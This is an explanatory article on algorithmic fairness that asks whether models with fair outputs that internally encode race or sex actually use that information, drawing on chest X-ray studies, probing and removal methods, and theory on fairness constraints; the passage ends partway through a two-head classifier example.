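# Is a Fair Output Enough When a Model Internally Encodes Race, Sex or Other Protected Attributes?

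## What does it mean for a model with fair outputs to encode a protected attribute?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly across groups. Researchers call characteristics such as race, sex and age protected attributes because law or ethics restricts treating people differently based on them. Banks, hospitals and employers use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a scan or an interview. Most fairness audits measure how many people from each group the model approved and how often it was wrong about them. Other researchers examine the inside of models, and they keep finding that a model can contain enough information to reveal people's race and sex even when neither was provided as an input.

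Suppose a model's decisions pass a fairness audit, but anyone with access to its internal calculations could sort the applicants by race. It isn't obvious whether anything is wrong with this model. The answer depends a lot on what "fair" means, and even more on the difference between containing information and acting on it.

### Representations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages, called layers. Given a chest X-ray as a grid of pixel brightnesses, the first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixels, the next layer computes another list from that one, and so on, until the last layer produces an output such as the probability of pneumonia. The lists in between are the model's representations. Training adjusts the calculations to make the outputs more accurate, but no engineer decides what each number stands for. The numbers end up carrying information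 that helps produce the output, along with a good deal of incidental information.

To find out whether a representation contains information about race, researchers train a probe, a separate and usually simple classifier whose only input is the representation. They freeze the original model, run many people's records through it, collect the representations, and fit the probe to predict each person's recorded race. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the values in the representation and computes *ŷ = g(Wh + b)*, where *h* is the representation, *W* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and *g* converts the result into a probability for each group. If the probe predicts race better than chance for people outside its training data, the model encodes race. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and adds that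 the result depends on the dataset as well as the model, so one model can encode race more strongly among one hospital's patients than among another's.

A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, classes this as a correlational finding, which is weaker than a causal claim about what information the model uses. A failed probe is harder to interpret, since the information may be absent or may be encoded in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

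Most results in this field are reported as an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen person outside it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation of the two groups gets 1.

### What counts as a fair output

Output fairness covers any standard an auditor can check using only a model's decisions or scores. There are several such standards, and they conflict. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A, 60 of whom would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, 40 of whom would.

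*Demographic parity* requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. *Equalized odds* requires the groups to have the same true-positive rate (the share of good payers who get a loan) and the same false-positive rate (the share of defaulters who get one). *Calibration by group* requires the model's scores to match actual repayment rates within each group. For example, of the people given a 70% chance of repaying, 70% should repay in both A and B.

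A bank with perfect foresight would approve 60 people from A and 40 from B. This satisfies equalized odds and calibration but fails demographic parity. If the bank must instead approve 50 from each group, it will at best turn away 10 good payers from A and lend to 10 defaulters from B. The true-positive rate is then 83% in A and 100% in B, and the false-positive rate is zero in A and 17% in B, which violates equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues give the general rule that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. Here the gap is 20 points and the error rates are 10% and 10%, so the bank's total error is the lowest possible. Equalized odds, when applied to the scores themselves, also conflicts with calibration if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

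A model with "fair outputs" is fair by some criterion, and a different criterion can give the opposite verdict. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals. Within each hospital, no model differed significantly by race in how well it ranked images with a disease finding above images without it. But each model calls an image positive when its score exceeds a threshold shared by all patients. At that threshold, false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 extra false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median gap of 6. All of these models would pass an audit of ranking, but most would fail an audit of equalized odds at the first hospital, and nearly half would fail at the second.

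A *matched-pair test* works on individual cases. The auditor submits the same application twice, changing only a sign of group membership such as a name, and the output counts as fair if the decision stays the same. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to language models that recommend films, books and games. Two prompts gave the same history of preferences, but one said the user was a woman and the other said the user was a man. Other pairs varied age and race. For most combinations of model, domain and attribute, the divergence between the two recommendation lists was between 0.40 and 0.98, where 1 means they had nothing in common. Some of that divergence might follow from any small change of wording, but these models would struggle to pass a matched-pair test.

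Matched pairs also have limitations. A lender that ignores names but marks down certain postcodes will pass a test that varies only the name, even if postcode is a proxy for race (an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected one). The method also suits text much better than images. Nobody can change the race in an X-ray and hold everything else fixed because, as Parikh and colleagues point out, changing a demographic attribute may also change anatomy and how a disease appears.

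### Leaving race out of the inputs

Withholding people's race from a model won't keep race out, because other data can reveal it. The best-known evidence comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from three large collections, and it stayed above 0.91 when they tested a network on a collection it had not trained on. It was 0.87 to 0.96 per patient study for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

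Radiologists widely believe that they can't do this. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that belief in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They asked three board-certified radiologists, each with over ten years of chest imaging experience, to judge patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race.

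Gichoya and colleagues then went looking for a mundane explanation. Perhaps the networks were picking up body size, or the fact that some diseases are commoner in some groups. If so, those facts alone should predict race about as well as the images do, and they don't:

| What the predictor had to work with | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray images | 0.97–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
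| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.95–0.96 |

The signal also wasn't confined to one part of the image. Blanking out any ninth of the image made no real difference, and a single ninth was usually almost as good as the whole. Networks still did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. However, a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group scored only 0.75, so disease may carry more of the signal than the labels alone suggest. The team never isolated the features responsible, but later work has found partial answers. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises findings that the patient's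 position during the X-ray contributes a lot, and that a count alone of how many pixels have each brightness is enough to predict race to some degree.

All of those networks were trained to predict race, so the results establish that the images contain that information. Race is harder to predict from the representations of models trained for other tasks, and the results vary more. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a network they had trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its last representation. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. Yang and colleagues probed CheXzero, which learned from X-rays and their reports without demographic labels, and got 0.78 for Black patients, 0.92 for women and 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40. Sutariya and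 Petersen got only 0.64 for race. They had kept only frontal views, used one image per patient and randomly rotated and flipped the training images, and earlier studies had linked some of these precautions to weaker demographic signals. How strongly a diagnostic model encodes race seems to depend quite a lot on how people build it.

Models can predict race from other medical data as well as X-rays. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, predicted whether intensive-care patients were Black or White from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, with an AUC of 0.74. They had matched the patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Pulse oximeters partly explain the result, because they measure oxygen by shining light through the skin, and skin colour affects the reading. Without the blood pressure data, the AUC was 0.72 with oxygen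 values from these devices and 0.60 with values from a line in the artery. Oximeter readings would therefore still carry some information about race after a hospital deleted the race column from its records.

### Encoding and use

None of this says what a model does with the information. Take a hiring model whose last representation holds just two numbers: *q*, the applicant's qualification score, and *g*, which is 0 for members of group A and 1 for members of group B. An output layer combines them, and the firm interviews everyone whose result is 6 or more. Compare two output layers:

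- Neutral: result = *q*
- Penalising: result = *q* − 2*g*

An applicant from A with a qualification score of 7 gets an interview with either layer. An equally qualified applicant from B also scores 7 and gets an interview with the neutral layer, but scores 5 and is rejected with the penalising layer. If each group has one applicant at every score from 1 to 10, five people from each group get interviews with the neutral layer, compared with five from A and three from B with the penalising layer.

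A probe trained on the pair (*q*, *g*) puts all its weight on *g* and identifies everyone's group without error, so its AUC is 1 for both the neutral model and the penalising model. The scores match because the probe doesn't use the output layer. The probe's score alone therefore can't show whether a model treats B equally or docks B two points.

An intervention that changes *g* from 1 to 0 and leaves *q* alone tells the two layers apart. With the neutral layer, no applicant's outcome changes. With the penalising layer, applicants from B who scored 6 or 7 go from rejection to interview. A model *uses* an attribute if changing only its encoded value would change some outputs. It need not change all of them. An applicant from B with a 9 gets an interview either way, so an audit that sampled only strong candidates would miss the penalty. Real networks spread group information over hundreds of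 numbers, with no single *g* to reset, so finding out whether they use it takes separate experiments.

Sutariya and Petersen correctly point out that a model's ability to identify race doesn't imply that the model uses it. Gichoya and colleagues write that the ability to predict race is "itself not the issue of importance", and that their study established no new disparities. Yet they also conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race. They infer this because networks can learn race from scans and earlier studies had found unequal error rates. Both could be true of a model that didn't use race, for example if one group's images were of poorer quality.

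Deleting *g* would not remove all group information from the representation either. Suppose that only *q* remains, and that B's applicants are somewhat better qualified, with scores from 3 to 12 while A's range from 1 to 10. A probe that guesses "B" for high scores reaches an AUC of 0.68, because out of the 100 possible pairs of one applicant from each group, the applicant from B scores higher in 64 and ties in 8. That is higher than the AUC of Sutariya and Petersen's probe on real X-rays, even though this representation contains only qualification. Parikh and colleagues make the same argument about medicine: if symptoms or disease rates differ between groups, a representation of purely medical facts will reveal group membership. The definition of use also becomes hard to apply here, because changing the encoded group means changing the qualification too.

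### Three positions

Some people hold that only outputs matter, so the neutral hiring model is fair and the probe's success has no bearing on its fairness. Parikh and colleagues supply much of the support for this view by arguing that decodability does not by itself explain unfairness. They don't fully share it, though, because they also want developers to reduce any encoding beyond what accurate and fair prediction needs. Others hold that internal inferences matter whatever the decision, much as some legal rules depend on the reasons for a decision as well as its results. *When algorithms infer gender* reports one such objection, which is that using algorithms to classify people by race, often without their consent, risks reviving the idea that race is a biological category.

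A third view is that internal inferences matter as evidence of how the model will behave once the population, the prompt or the model's weights change. Lu and colleagues lean toward this view. They found matched pairs of prompts for which the recommendations stayed much the same while the internal representations moved comparatively far, and they conclude that audits of outputs alone are incomplete. That is a fair conclusion, but "far" is relative to the other pairs in their data, and the largest average movement they single out is 0.07 on a measure where 0 means no change in direction. The matched pairs also don't show that such movements predict unfair recommendations later.

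## Does a model that encodes race or sex use it?

As in the hiring example, a probe can detect race or sex in a model that doesn't use it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) sets out the possibilities with a toy example. Each point has two coordinates, as well as a colour and a shape. A network learns to predict the colour, and then someone trains a probe to predict the shape from the network's representation.

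Suppose colour depends only on the horizontal coordinate and shape only on the vertical one. The network keeps the horizontal coordinate to predict colour. The probe can't recover shape from that coordinate, and shape plays no part in the prediction.

Now suppose colour depends on the sum of the coordinates and shape on the difference between them. The network needs both coordinates to predict colour, so the probe can identify every point's shape, even though shape doesn't help predict colour.

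Or suppose nearly all the blue points are crosses and nearly all the orange points are circles. The probe succeeds again, but this time we can't tell sorting by colour from sorting by shape.

So a successful probe doesn't show whether a model depends on shape or just has a harmless overlap in features. If colour stands for disease and shape for race, a model may be safe to use if the two tasks merely share features, but may not be if they are inseparable.

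Glocker and colleagues then trained race probes on four networks, using X-rays from a public collection called CheXpert:

| What the network had learned | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients' X-rays | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients' X-rays only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

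A network trained on photographs can't have learned to pick out race in X-rays, but a probe of that network detected race as well as a probe of the disease model did. A probe can beat chance even on the output of random calculations, because they preserve enough of the image. Much of what the probe detects is already in the X-ray, so its score is weak evidence of what the disease model learned.

Probes have a similar weakness on language models. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which probes beat chance at predicting meaningless noise labels, which a model is very unlikely to use.

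### Looking for use without intervening

Glocker and colleagues wanted to know whether race explained the differences in their models' error rates. They trained one standard image network on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The two collections hold about 310,000 scans of 86,000 patients. The team set each network's threshold so that its overall false-positive rate was 20%. One output is "no finding", meaning the scan looks healthy, so a false positive for that output is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy.

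Black patients had more of these errors, but the groups also differed in age and disease rates. In CheXpert, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than the others, and in MIMIC-CXR, 38% of their scans had no finding, compared with about 30% for the other groups. The team therefore kept the models the same and resampled the test sets, repeating some scans and dropping others until the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates.

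| | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients passed as healthy, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Sick patients passed as healthy, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Pleural effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

After resampling, the gap in missed disease vanished in CheXpert and shrank from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR. But resampling made no difference for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the models still detected five or six fewer cases per hundred in Black patients. The network trained on CheXpert misclassified 25% of sick Black patients in MIMIC-CXR as healthy, the same share as the network trained on MIMIC-CXR.

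Resampling can account for a gap without showing what a model computes. To get closer to that, the team trained a multitask network to predict disease, sex and race from one shared representation. If race helped to detect disease, forcing it into the representation should have improved detection, but it didn't. The ordinary disease model doesn't appear to have already contained all the racial information it could use, which would also explain the lack of improvement. If it had, a race probe on that model should have come close to the multitask network's own race predictions, but the probe's AUC was about 0.17 lower.

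The team also plotted the representations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data varies most. In the ordinary model, patients didn't visibly group by race or sex along the main directions, although younger patients did cluster near "no finding". In the multitask network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are largely unrelated at the output. But the method always produces directions at right angles, so the angles aren't evidence of this. The better evidence is that racial groups mostly didn't differ along the disease direction.

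Plots like these can also miss attributes that a model encodes. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports no clear pattern by group in similar plots, even though classifiers could recover the attributes from the same data. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their models used race, but they warn that they could have missed weak links, and their statistical tests detected a shift in the pleural effusion output for Black patients.

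### Removing the information, or swapping it

A more direct approach is to change the representation and see whether the outputs change. Elazar and colleagues did this by removing information, a method they call amnesic probing. They applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence, to find out whether it uses grammatical properties such as parts of speech. It works as follows:

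1. Train a linear probe, with weights *W*, to predict the property from the representation *h*.
2. Replace *h* with *Ph*, where the matrix *P* deletes every direction the probe relied on, so that *WPh* = 0.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its directions too, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Feed the cleaned representation to the rest of the model, which stays frozen, and compare its predictions with the originals.

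Deleting anything might damage a model, so the team also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT got 94% of words right when it could see them. Deleting the directions that revealed broad parts of speech reduced this to 62%, compared with 90% after deleting random ones, so BERT does seem to use parts of speech. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the most common label, but deleting that information left BERT's accuracy at 94%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

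The main difficulty is that removing a property also removes whatever is correlated with it. To test this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the true labels and retrained its final step. For parts of speech, accuracy recovered fully. For grammatical dependencies, where the method had deleted 738 directions, accuracy reached only 74%, so the method had removed more than the information it targeted. In CheXpert, deleting every direction that predicts race would probably also delete some information about age, since the Black patients are younger. A change in the diagnoses could then be due to the loss of either race or age information.

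The method can also fail to detect that a model uses an attribute. It removes only information that a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild some of it. When the team removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points.

Instead of removing the group information, we can swap it, as when we reset *g* in the hiring model. When the information is spread over many numbers, a simple way to do this is to compute the average representation of each group, *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub>, add *m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub> to the representation of each person in B, run the remaining layers and count the decisions that change. A swap fits the definition of use better than removal, because removal leaves a person with no group, a case that may never have occurred in training. But the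 averages also reflect other differences between the groups, so in CheXpert, moving a White patient's representation towards the Black average would also make the patient look younger.

Researchers can also switch off parts of a network. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) describes an experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers switched off individual attention heads, which are small units working in parallel within a layer, by replacing each head's output with its average. A single head in the final layer accounted for much of the gender bias in CLIP's guesses about people's occupations. This is good evidence that CLIP uses something in that head, but not necessarily gender, because switching off a head removes everything it carries. Switching it off also didn't make CLIP neutral, since some predictions became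 biased in a different direction.

### What diagnostic classifiers need

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the removal idea to medicine in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They took representations of 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images from six foundation models, which are large pretrained models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. They considered 24 patient attributes, including sex, race, age and various illnesses. For each attribute, they used linear regression to find the part of the representation that the attribute could predict, subtracted it, and trained new classifiers for ten X-ray findings on the remainder. They used the drop in AUC to measure how much the classifiers depended on the attribute.

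Sex was the easiest attribute to predict, with a probe AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. Race had a probe AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered classifier AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict than either, with a probe AUC of 0.77, yet removing it lowered classifier AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much as removing race. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding being classified (the absolute log odds ratio) explained about half of the variation in these drops, and encoding strength explained less than one additional percentage point.

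This also explains why the results for age differ from those for sex. Age is strongly encoded, but it is also associated with conditions such as an enlarged heart, and removing it lowered performance by 0.012. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, likewise found that erasing linearly decodable demographic information from chest X-ray representations reduced age-related gaps in underdiagnosis.

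*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) reports similar results from artificial brain scans with known disease effects and known biases. The network encoded the biases throughout its layers, but stronger encoding didn't necessarily mean that it used them as a shortcut. Evidence from models trained on real images is mixed. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) reports a correlation between encoding and unfairness, while *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) concludes that strong encoding doesn't reliably predict fair outcomes.

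Kim and colleagues measure only what they call "linear use". After the subtraction, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex classifier could in principle use both. But when Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five attributes with a nonlinear form of erasure, sex and race still had the smallest effects.

A bigger problem is that they trained new classifiers after each removal, whereas Elazar and colleagues kept the rest of the model frozen. If two features carry the same information, a new classifier can rely on one when the other is removed, and performance will barely drop even if the original classifier gave weight to both. The experiment shows that these classifiers barely need linear information about race, which isn't quite the same as showing that a particular classifier doesn't use it.

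### Gaps at a shared threshold

If encoding caused the gaps in error rates, changing how a model learns its representations should change the gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this with 299 models, in addition to their 117 that differed by race in false-positive rates but not significantly in ranking. The additional models used 23 encoders (the part of a model that produces the representation). The team had trained 22 of these further on chest X-rays in various ways, and the other had random weights. None of the 299 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, which measures ranking, within either hospital. False-positive rates differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other.

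The way the team trained the encoder hardly changed the gap within hospitals. The median gap was 8.9 percentage points for encoders trained on the ordinary data and 9.6 for those trained on equal numbers from each racial category. It was 9.2 when the team deleted words for race, sex and age from the accompanying reports, and 10.2 when they added a sentence stating them. With the random encoder, the median gap was 9.3, and the gap was significant for all 13 findings.

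The result undermines the idea that the gap arises because encoders learn to represent race during training, but it doesn't rule out a role for encoding. A probe could still predict race from Glocker and colleagues' random network with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.75, so the final classifier could still be using racial information that passes from the image through a random encoder.

The pattern of errors doesn't settle this either. Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve, sick patients' scores follow the same curve further to the right, and the AUC is 0.87. The threshold is set so that 20% of healthy patients in group A exceed it. If every score in group B is then raised by 0.3 standard deviations, the AUC within B is still 0.87, because sick and healthy patients' scores have moved together. But 29% of B's healthy patients now exceed the threshold, and the model detects 85% of B's sick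 patients, compared with 77% of A's. Lotfinia and colleagues' models behaved somewhat like this. In 60 of the 117 models at one hospital, about twice as many as chance would predict, the racial group with the fewest false alarms also had the fewest detections.

A model that explicitly used race could produce such a shift. The penalising hiring model does this by subtracting two points from everyone in B, which leaves the order within B unchanged. But a model with no term for race could produce the same shift if B's patients had more of some other illness that made their lungs look abnormal. Comparing patients only within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view left significant gaps in 88 of the 117 models, so differences in hospital, age and view don't fully explain the gaps.

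The same arithmetic shows a weakness in Kim and colleagues' measure. If group B makes up a fifth of the patients and disease is equally common in both groups, the 0.3 shift changes the AUC for all patients together by less than 0.002. Removing race lowered their classifiers' AUC by about the same amount. A race term could cause nine extra false alarms per hundred healthy patients and still look negligible in their results. They also used a measure that does depend on the threshold, and it ranked the attributes in the same order, but it too was a single figure for all patients.

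Kim and colleagues also report that removing race barely changed the AUC gap between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. This isn't strong evidence that race didn't cause the gap, because much of the gap may have been sampling noise. They define it as the best group's AUC minus the worst group's, which can't be negative and tends to grow with noise. On data from the same hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median gap of 0.060 and calculated that chance alone would produce 0.046. They didn't show that the groups' AUCs are equal, though, since their test at that hospital would typically have missed a gap smaller than about 0.08.

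### When separate treatment does appear

Encoding does at least give a model the opportunity to treat groups differently. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) derives this from the law of total probability. If *x* is an image, *y* a diagnosis and *a* a group, then

*p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)*

The last term is the probability that a person belongs to a given group, based on the image. If it is close to 0 or 1 for each group, the model can learn a separate rule for every group. If the image contains no information about group, the term equals the group's share of the population, and the model applies the same weighted average of those rules to everyone.

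One worry is that foundation models that strongly encode race or sex will also use it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared such a model with their ordinary CheXpert network. Along the three main directions of the foundation model's representation, 10 of 12 comparisons between racial groups or sexes showed significant differences, against 4 of 12 for the ordinary network. Classifiers built on the foundation model also had larger gaps in performance. In detecting pleural effusion, they did about 11% worse for Black patients than their average across groups. The encoding may not explain the gaps, because the two models differed in other ways. Most of the chest X-rays used to train the foundation model came from India, and its developers didn't release the weights, so the researchers couldn't adjust its features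 to the new task.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes a cleaner experiment, on models that classify breast density from mammograms. The researchers corrupted the training labels of one group at a time. When the images didn't reveal the group, the bad labels affected all three groups, and the true-positive rate in each fell from about 0.92 to 0.83 when the threshold was also set on corrupted labels. When the images did reveal the group, and the corrupted labels belonged to one of the smaller groups, that group's true-positive rate fell while the others stayed close to normal. The model had learned something specific to the group with the bad labels. The distinguishable groups were makes of mammography machine, so the experiment shows that a model can use group information this way, but not how often it does so with race or sex.

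## Can equal outcomes be produced by sorting people by race or sex internally?

A model can use group information to remove a gap between groups as well as to create one. In the hiring example, suppose group A's applicants have qualification scores from 3 to 12 and group B's have scores from 1 to 10, with one applicant at each score. If the firm interviews everyone who scores 6 or more, seven people from A and five from B get interviews. An output layer that computes *q* + 2*g* gives everyone in B two extra points, so seven people from each group reach the cutoff. This model satisfies demographic parity, but it uses group membership. If we reset *g* to 0, the applicants from B who scored 4 or 5 lose their interviews.

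### Rebuilding an attribute the model never receives

Many developers want equal outcomes without a model that takes race or sex as an input. A common compromise is to use the attribute in training, to measure and reduce the gap between groups, and withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes and argue that withholding the attribute may achieve very little.

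If the other features *x* fully determine the attribute *z*, then *z = g(x)* for some function *g*. Any rule *f(x, z)* that treats the groups differently can then be rewritten as *f(x, g(x))*, which makes the same decision as *f(x, z)* for each person but takes only *x* as input. A sufficiently flexible model can learn this rewritten rule without receiving *z*.

Lipton and colleagues think such exact reconstruction is unlikely, though partial reconstruction is common. Reconstruction from images can be nearly exact, as the X-ray results for race suggest.

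### Why separate cutoffs are the most accurate route to parity

A model might be able to reconstruct race or sex and still have no reason to. The pressure to do so comes from asking for parity and accuracy together. Suppose a bank has five applicants from each group, with these chances of repaying a loan:

- Group A: 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 30%
- Group B: 80%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 10%

To make as many correct decisions as possible, the bank should lend to everyone above 50%, which means four people from A and two from B. Reaching parity requires changing at least two decisions. Rejecting the 60% applicant from A reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.2 on average, because a decision that was right 60% of the time is now right 40% of the time. Accepting the 45% applicant from B reduces it by another 0.1, for a total of 0.3. Accepting two more people from B instead would reduce it by 0.5, and rejecting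 two from A would reduce it by 0.6. The bank therefore loses the fewest correct decisions by lending to three people from each group, for example with a cutoff of 65% for A and 40% for B.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, among all rules that satisfy demographic parity, the most accurate one applies a separate cutoff to each group. The same holds if the rule only has to keep the gap in acceptance rates below some limit. A rule that lacks the attribute but accepts the same share of each group as the separate-cutoff rule can match its accuracy only by making the same decisions. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows everyone's true probabilities, which no bank does. It also measures accuracy against the recorded outcomes, even if those outcomes reflect past discrimination.

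A model that isn't given the protected attribute does best by inferring each person's group from other features. When those features only hint at the group, it will misjudge some people. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with invented hiring data in which past hiring depended only on work experience. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women had longer hair. A disparate learning process nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old practice because their hair was short, and several less experienced men with long hair gained jobs.

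A hiring model can use ordinary features as proxies for sex, just as it could use hair length, which nobody would knowingly give it. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a model that reaches parity by favouring applicants from sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants from machine learning.

Lipton and colleagues found a milder version in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the team introduced bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the disparate learning process tended to promote applicants who looked female on paper and demote those who looked male. Of the 43 applicants it switched from admitted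 to rejected, 5 were women. Separate cutoffs based on applicants' recorded sex would have avoided this, because they never change the order of candidates within a group.

Later proofs cover the case in which the model is unsure of someone's group. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derive the most accurate fair classifier when the attribute is hidden. For demographic parity between two groups, their rule reduces to accepting a person when

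*p(x) + a₁·r(x) + a₂ > 0*

Here *p(x)* is the probability of a good outcome, *r(x)* is the probability that the person belongs to the first group, and *a₁* and *a₂* are constants that depend on how much disparity is allowed. If *r(x)* is always 0 or 1, each group has its own cutoff. Otherwise, people whose group is unclear have a cutoff between those two. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) derives a similar rule for equal true-positive rates, so the result isn't limited to demographic parity.

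In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) extend the idea to predicted quantities such as salaries. They prove that the best prediction that satisfies parity relies on an estimate of the hidden attribute, and that it can reorder people within a group, as in the hair-length example. The estimate has to include the model's uncertainty. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) point out that guessing each person's group and then applying a correction designed for known groups generally fails to reach parity.

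All of these theorems describe the most accurate fair model. A lottery also satisfies demographic parity and doesn't sort anyone, so parity alone doesn't imply sorting. We can learn only from experiments whether real networks end up near the theoretical optimum.

### What fairness training did to image classifiers

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) ran the main experiments in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, using CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "young", "male" and "attractive". They picked nine labels and formed all 72 ordered pairs, with the first label as the one to predict and the second treated as the protected attribute. Most of the nine, such as eyeglasses, have no special standing in law or ethics. Sex or age was the protected attribute in 16 of the 72 pairs.

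For each pair, the team trained a standard image network to minimise its prediction error plus *λR*, where *R* is the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. A larger *λ* penalises this difference more heavily. The team trained networks with twelve values of *λ* and used a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from each network's last representation.

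Pressure to treat groups equally tended to make information about them easier to recover from the network, though one might expect the network to lose it. Probe accuracy tended to rise with *λ* in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. With "attractive" as the target and sex as the protected attribute, probe accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. In plots of the representations for "smiling", men's and women's faces were mixed together in the ordinary network but largely separate in the network trained with the penalty.

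The team saw a similar pattern with a method called massaging, which changes the training labels instead of adding a penalty. It relabels the most promising rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted, and the weakest accepted members of the advantaged group as rejected. On FairFace, another photo dataset, fairness training also tended to make race and gender easier to predict, although the team reduced race to white and non-white.

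These trends are good evidence that fairness training can increase encoding, but they don't yet establish use.

### A classifier with two heads

To get at use, Lohaus and colleagues built a model that openly does what they suspected the fair networks of doing. It has two output layers, or heads, that share the same last representation *z(x)*. One head, *f*, scores the task. The other, *g*, predicts the group, and its training encourages values close to 0 or 1. The final score is

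*F = f + a₁·g + a₂*

and the model accepts anyone with *F* above 0. This has almost the same form as the theoretical rule of Yang, Huang and Chang, except that *f* is a raw score and not a probability.

If *a₁* = 0.5 and *a₂* = −0.25, a person with *f* = −0.2 and *g* = 1 gets a final score of −0.2 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the model accepts them. If *g* = 0, the same person's score is −0.2 − 0.25 = −0.45, and the model rejects them. In effect, the cutoff for *f* is −0.25 when *g* = 1 and 0.25 when *g* = 0. The inferred group changes the outcome only for people whose *f* is between the two cutoffs.

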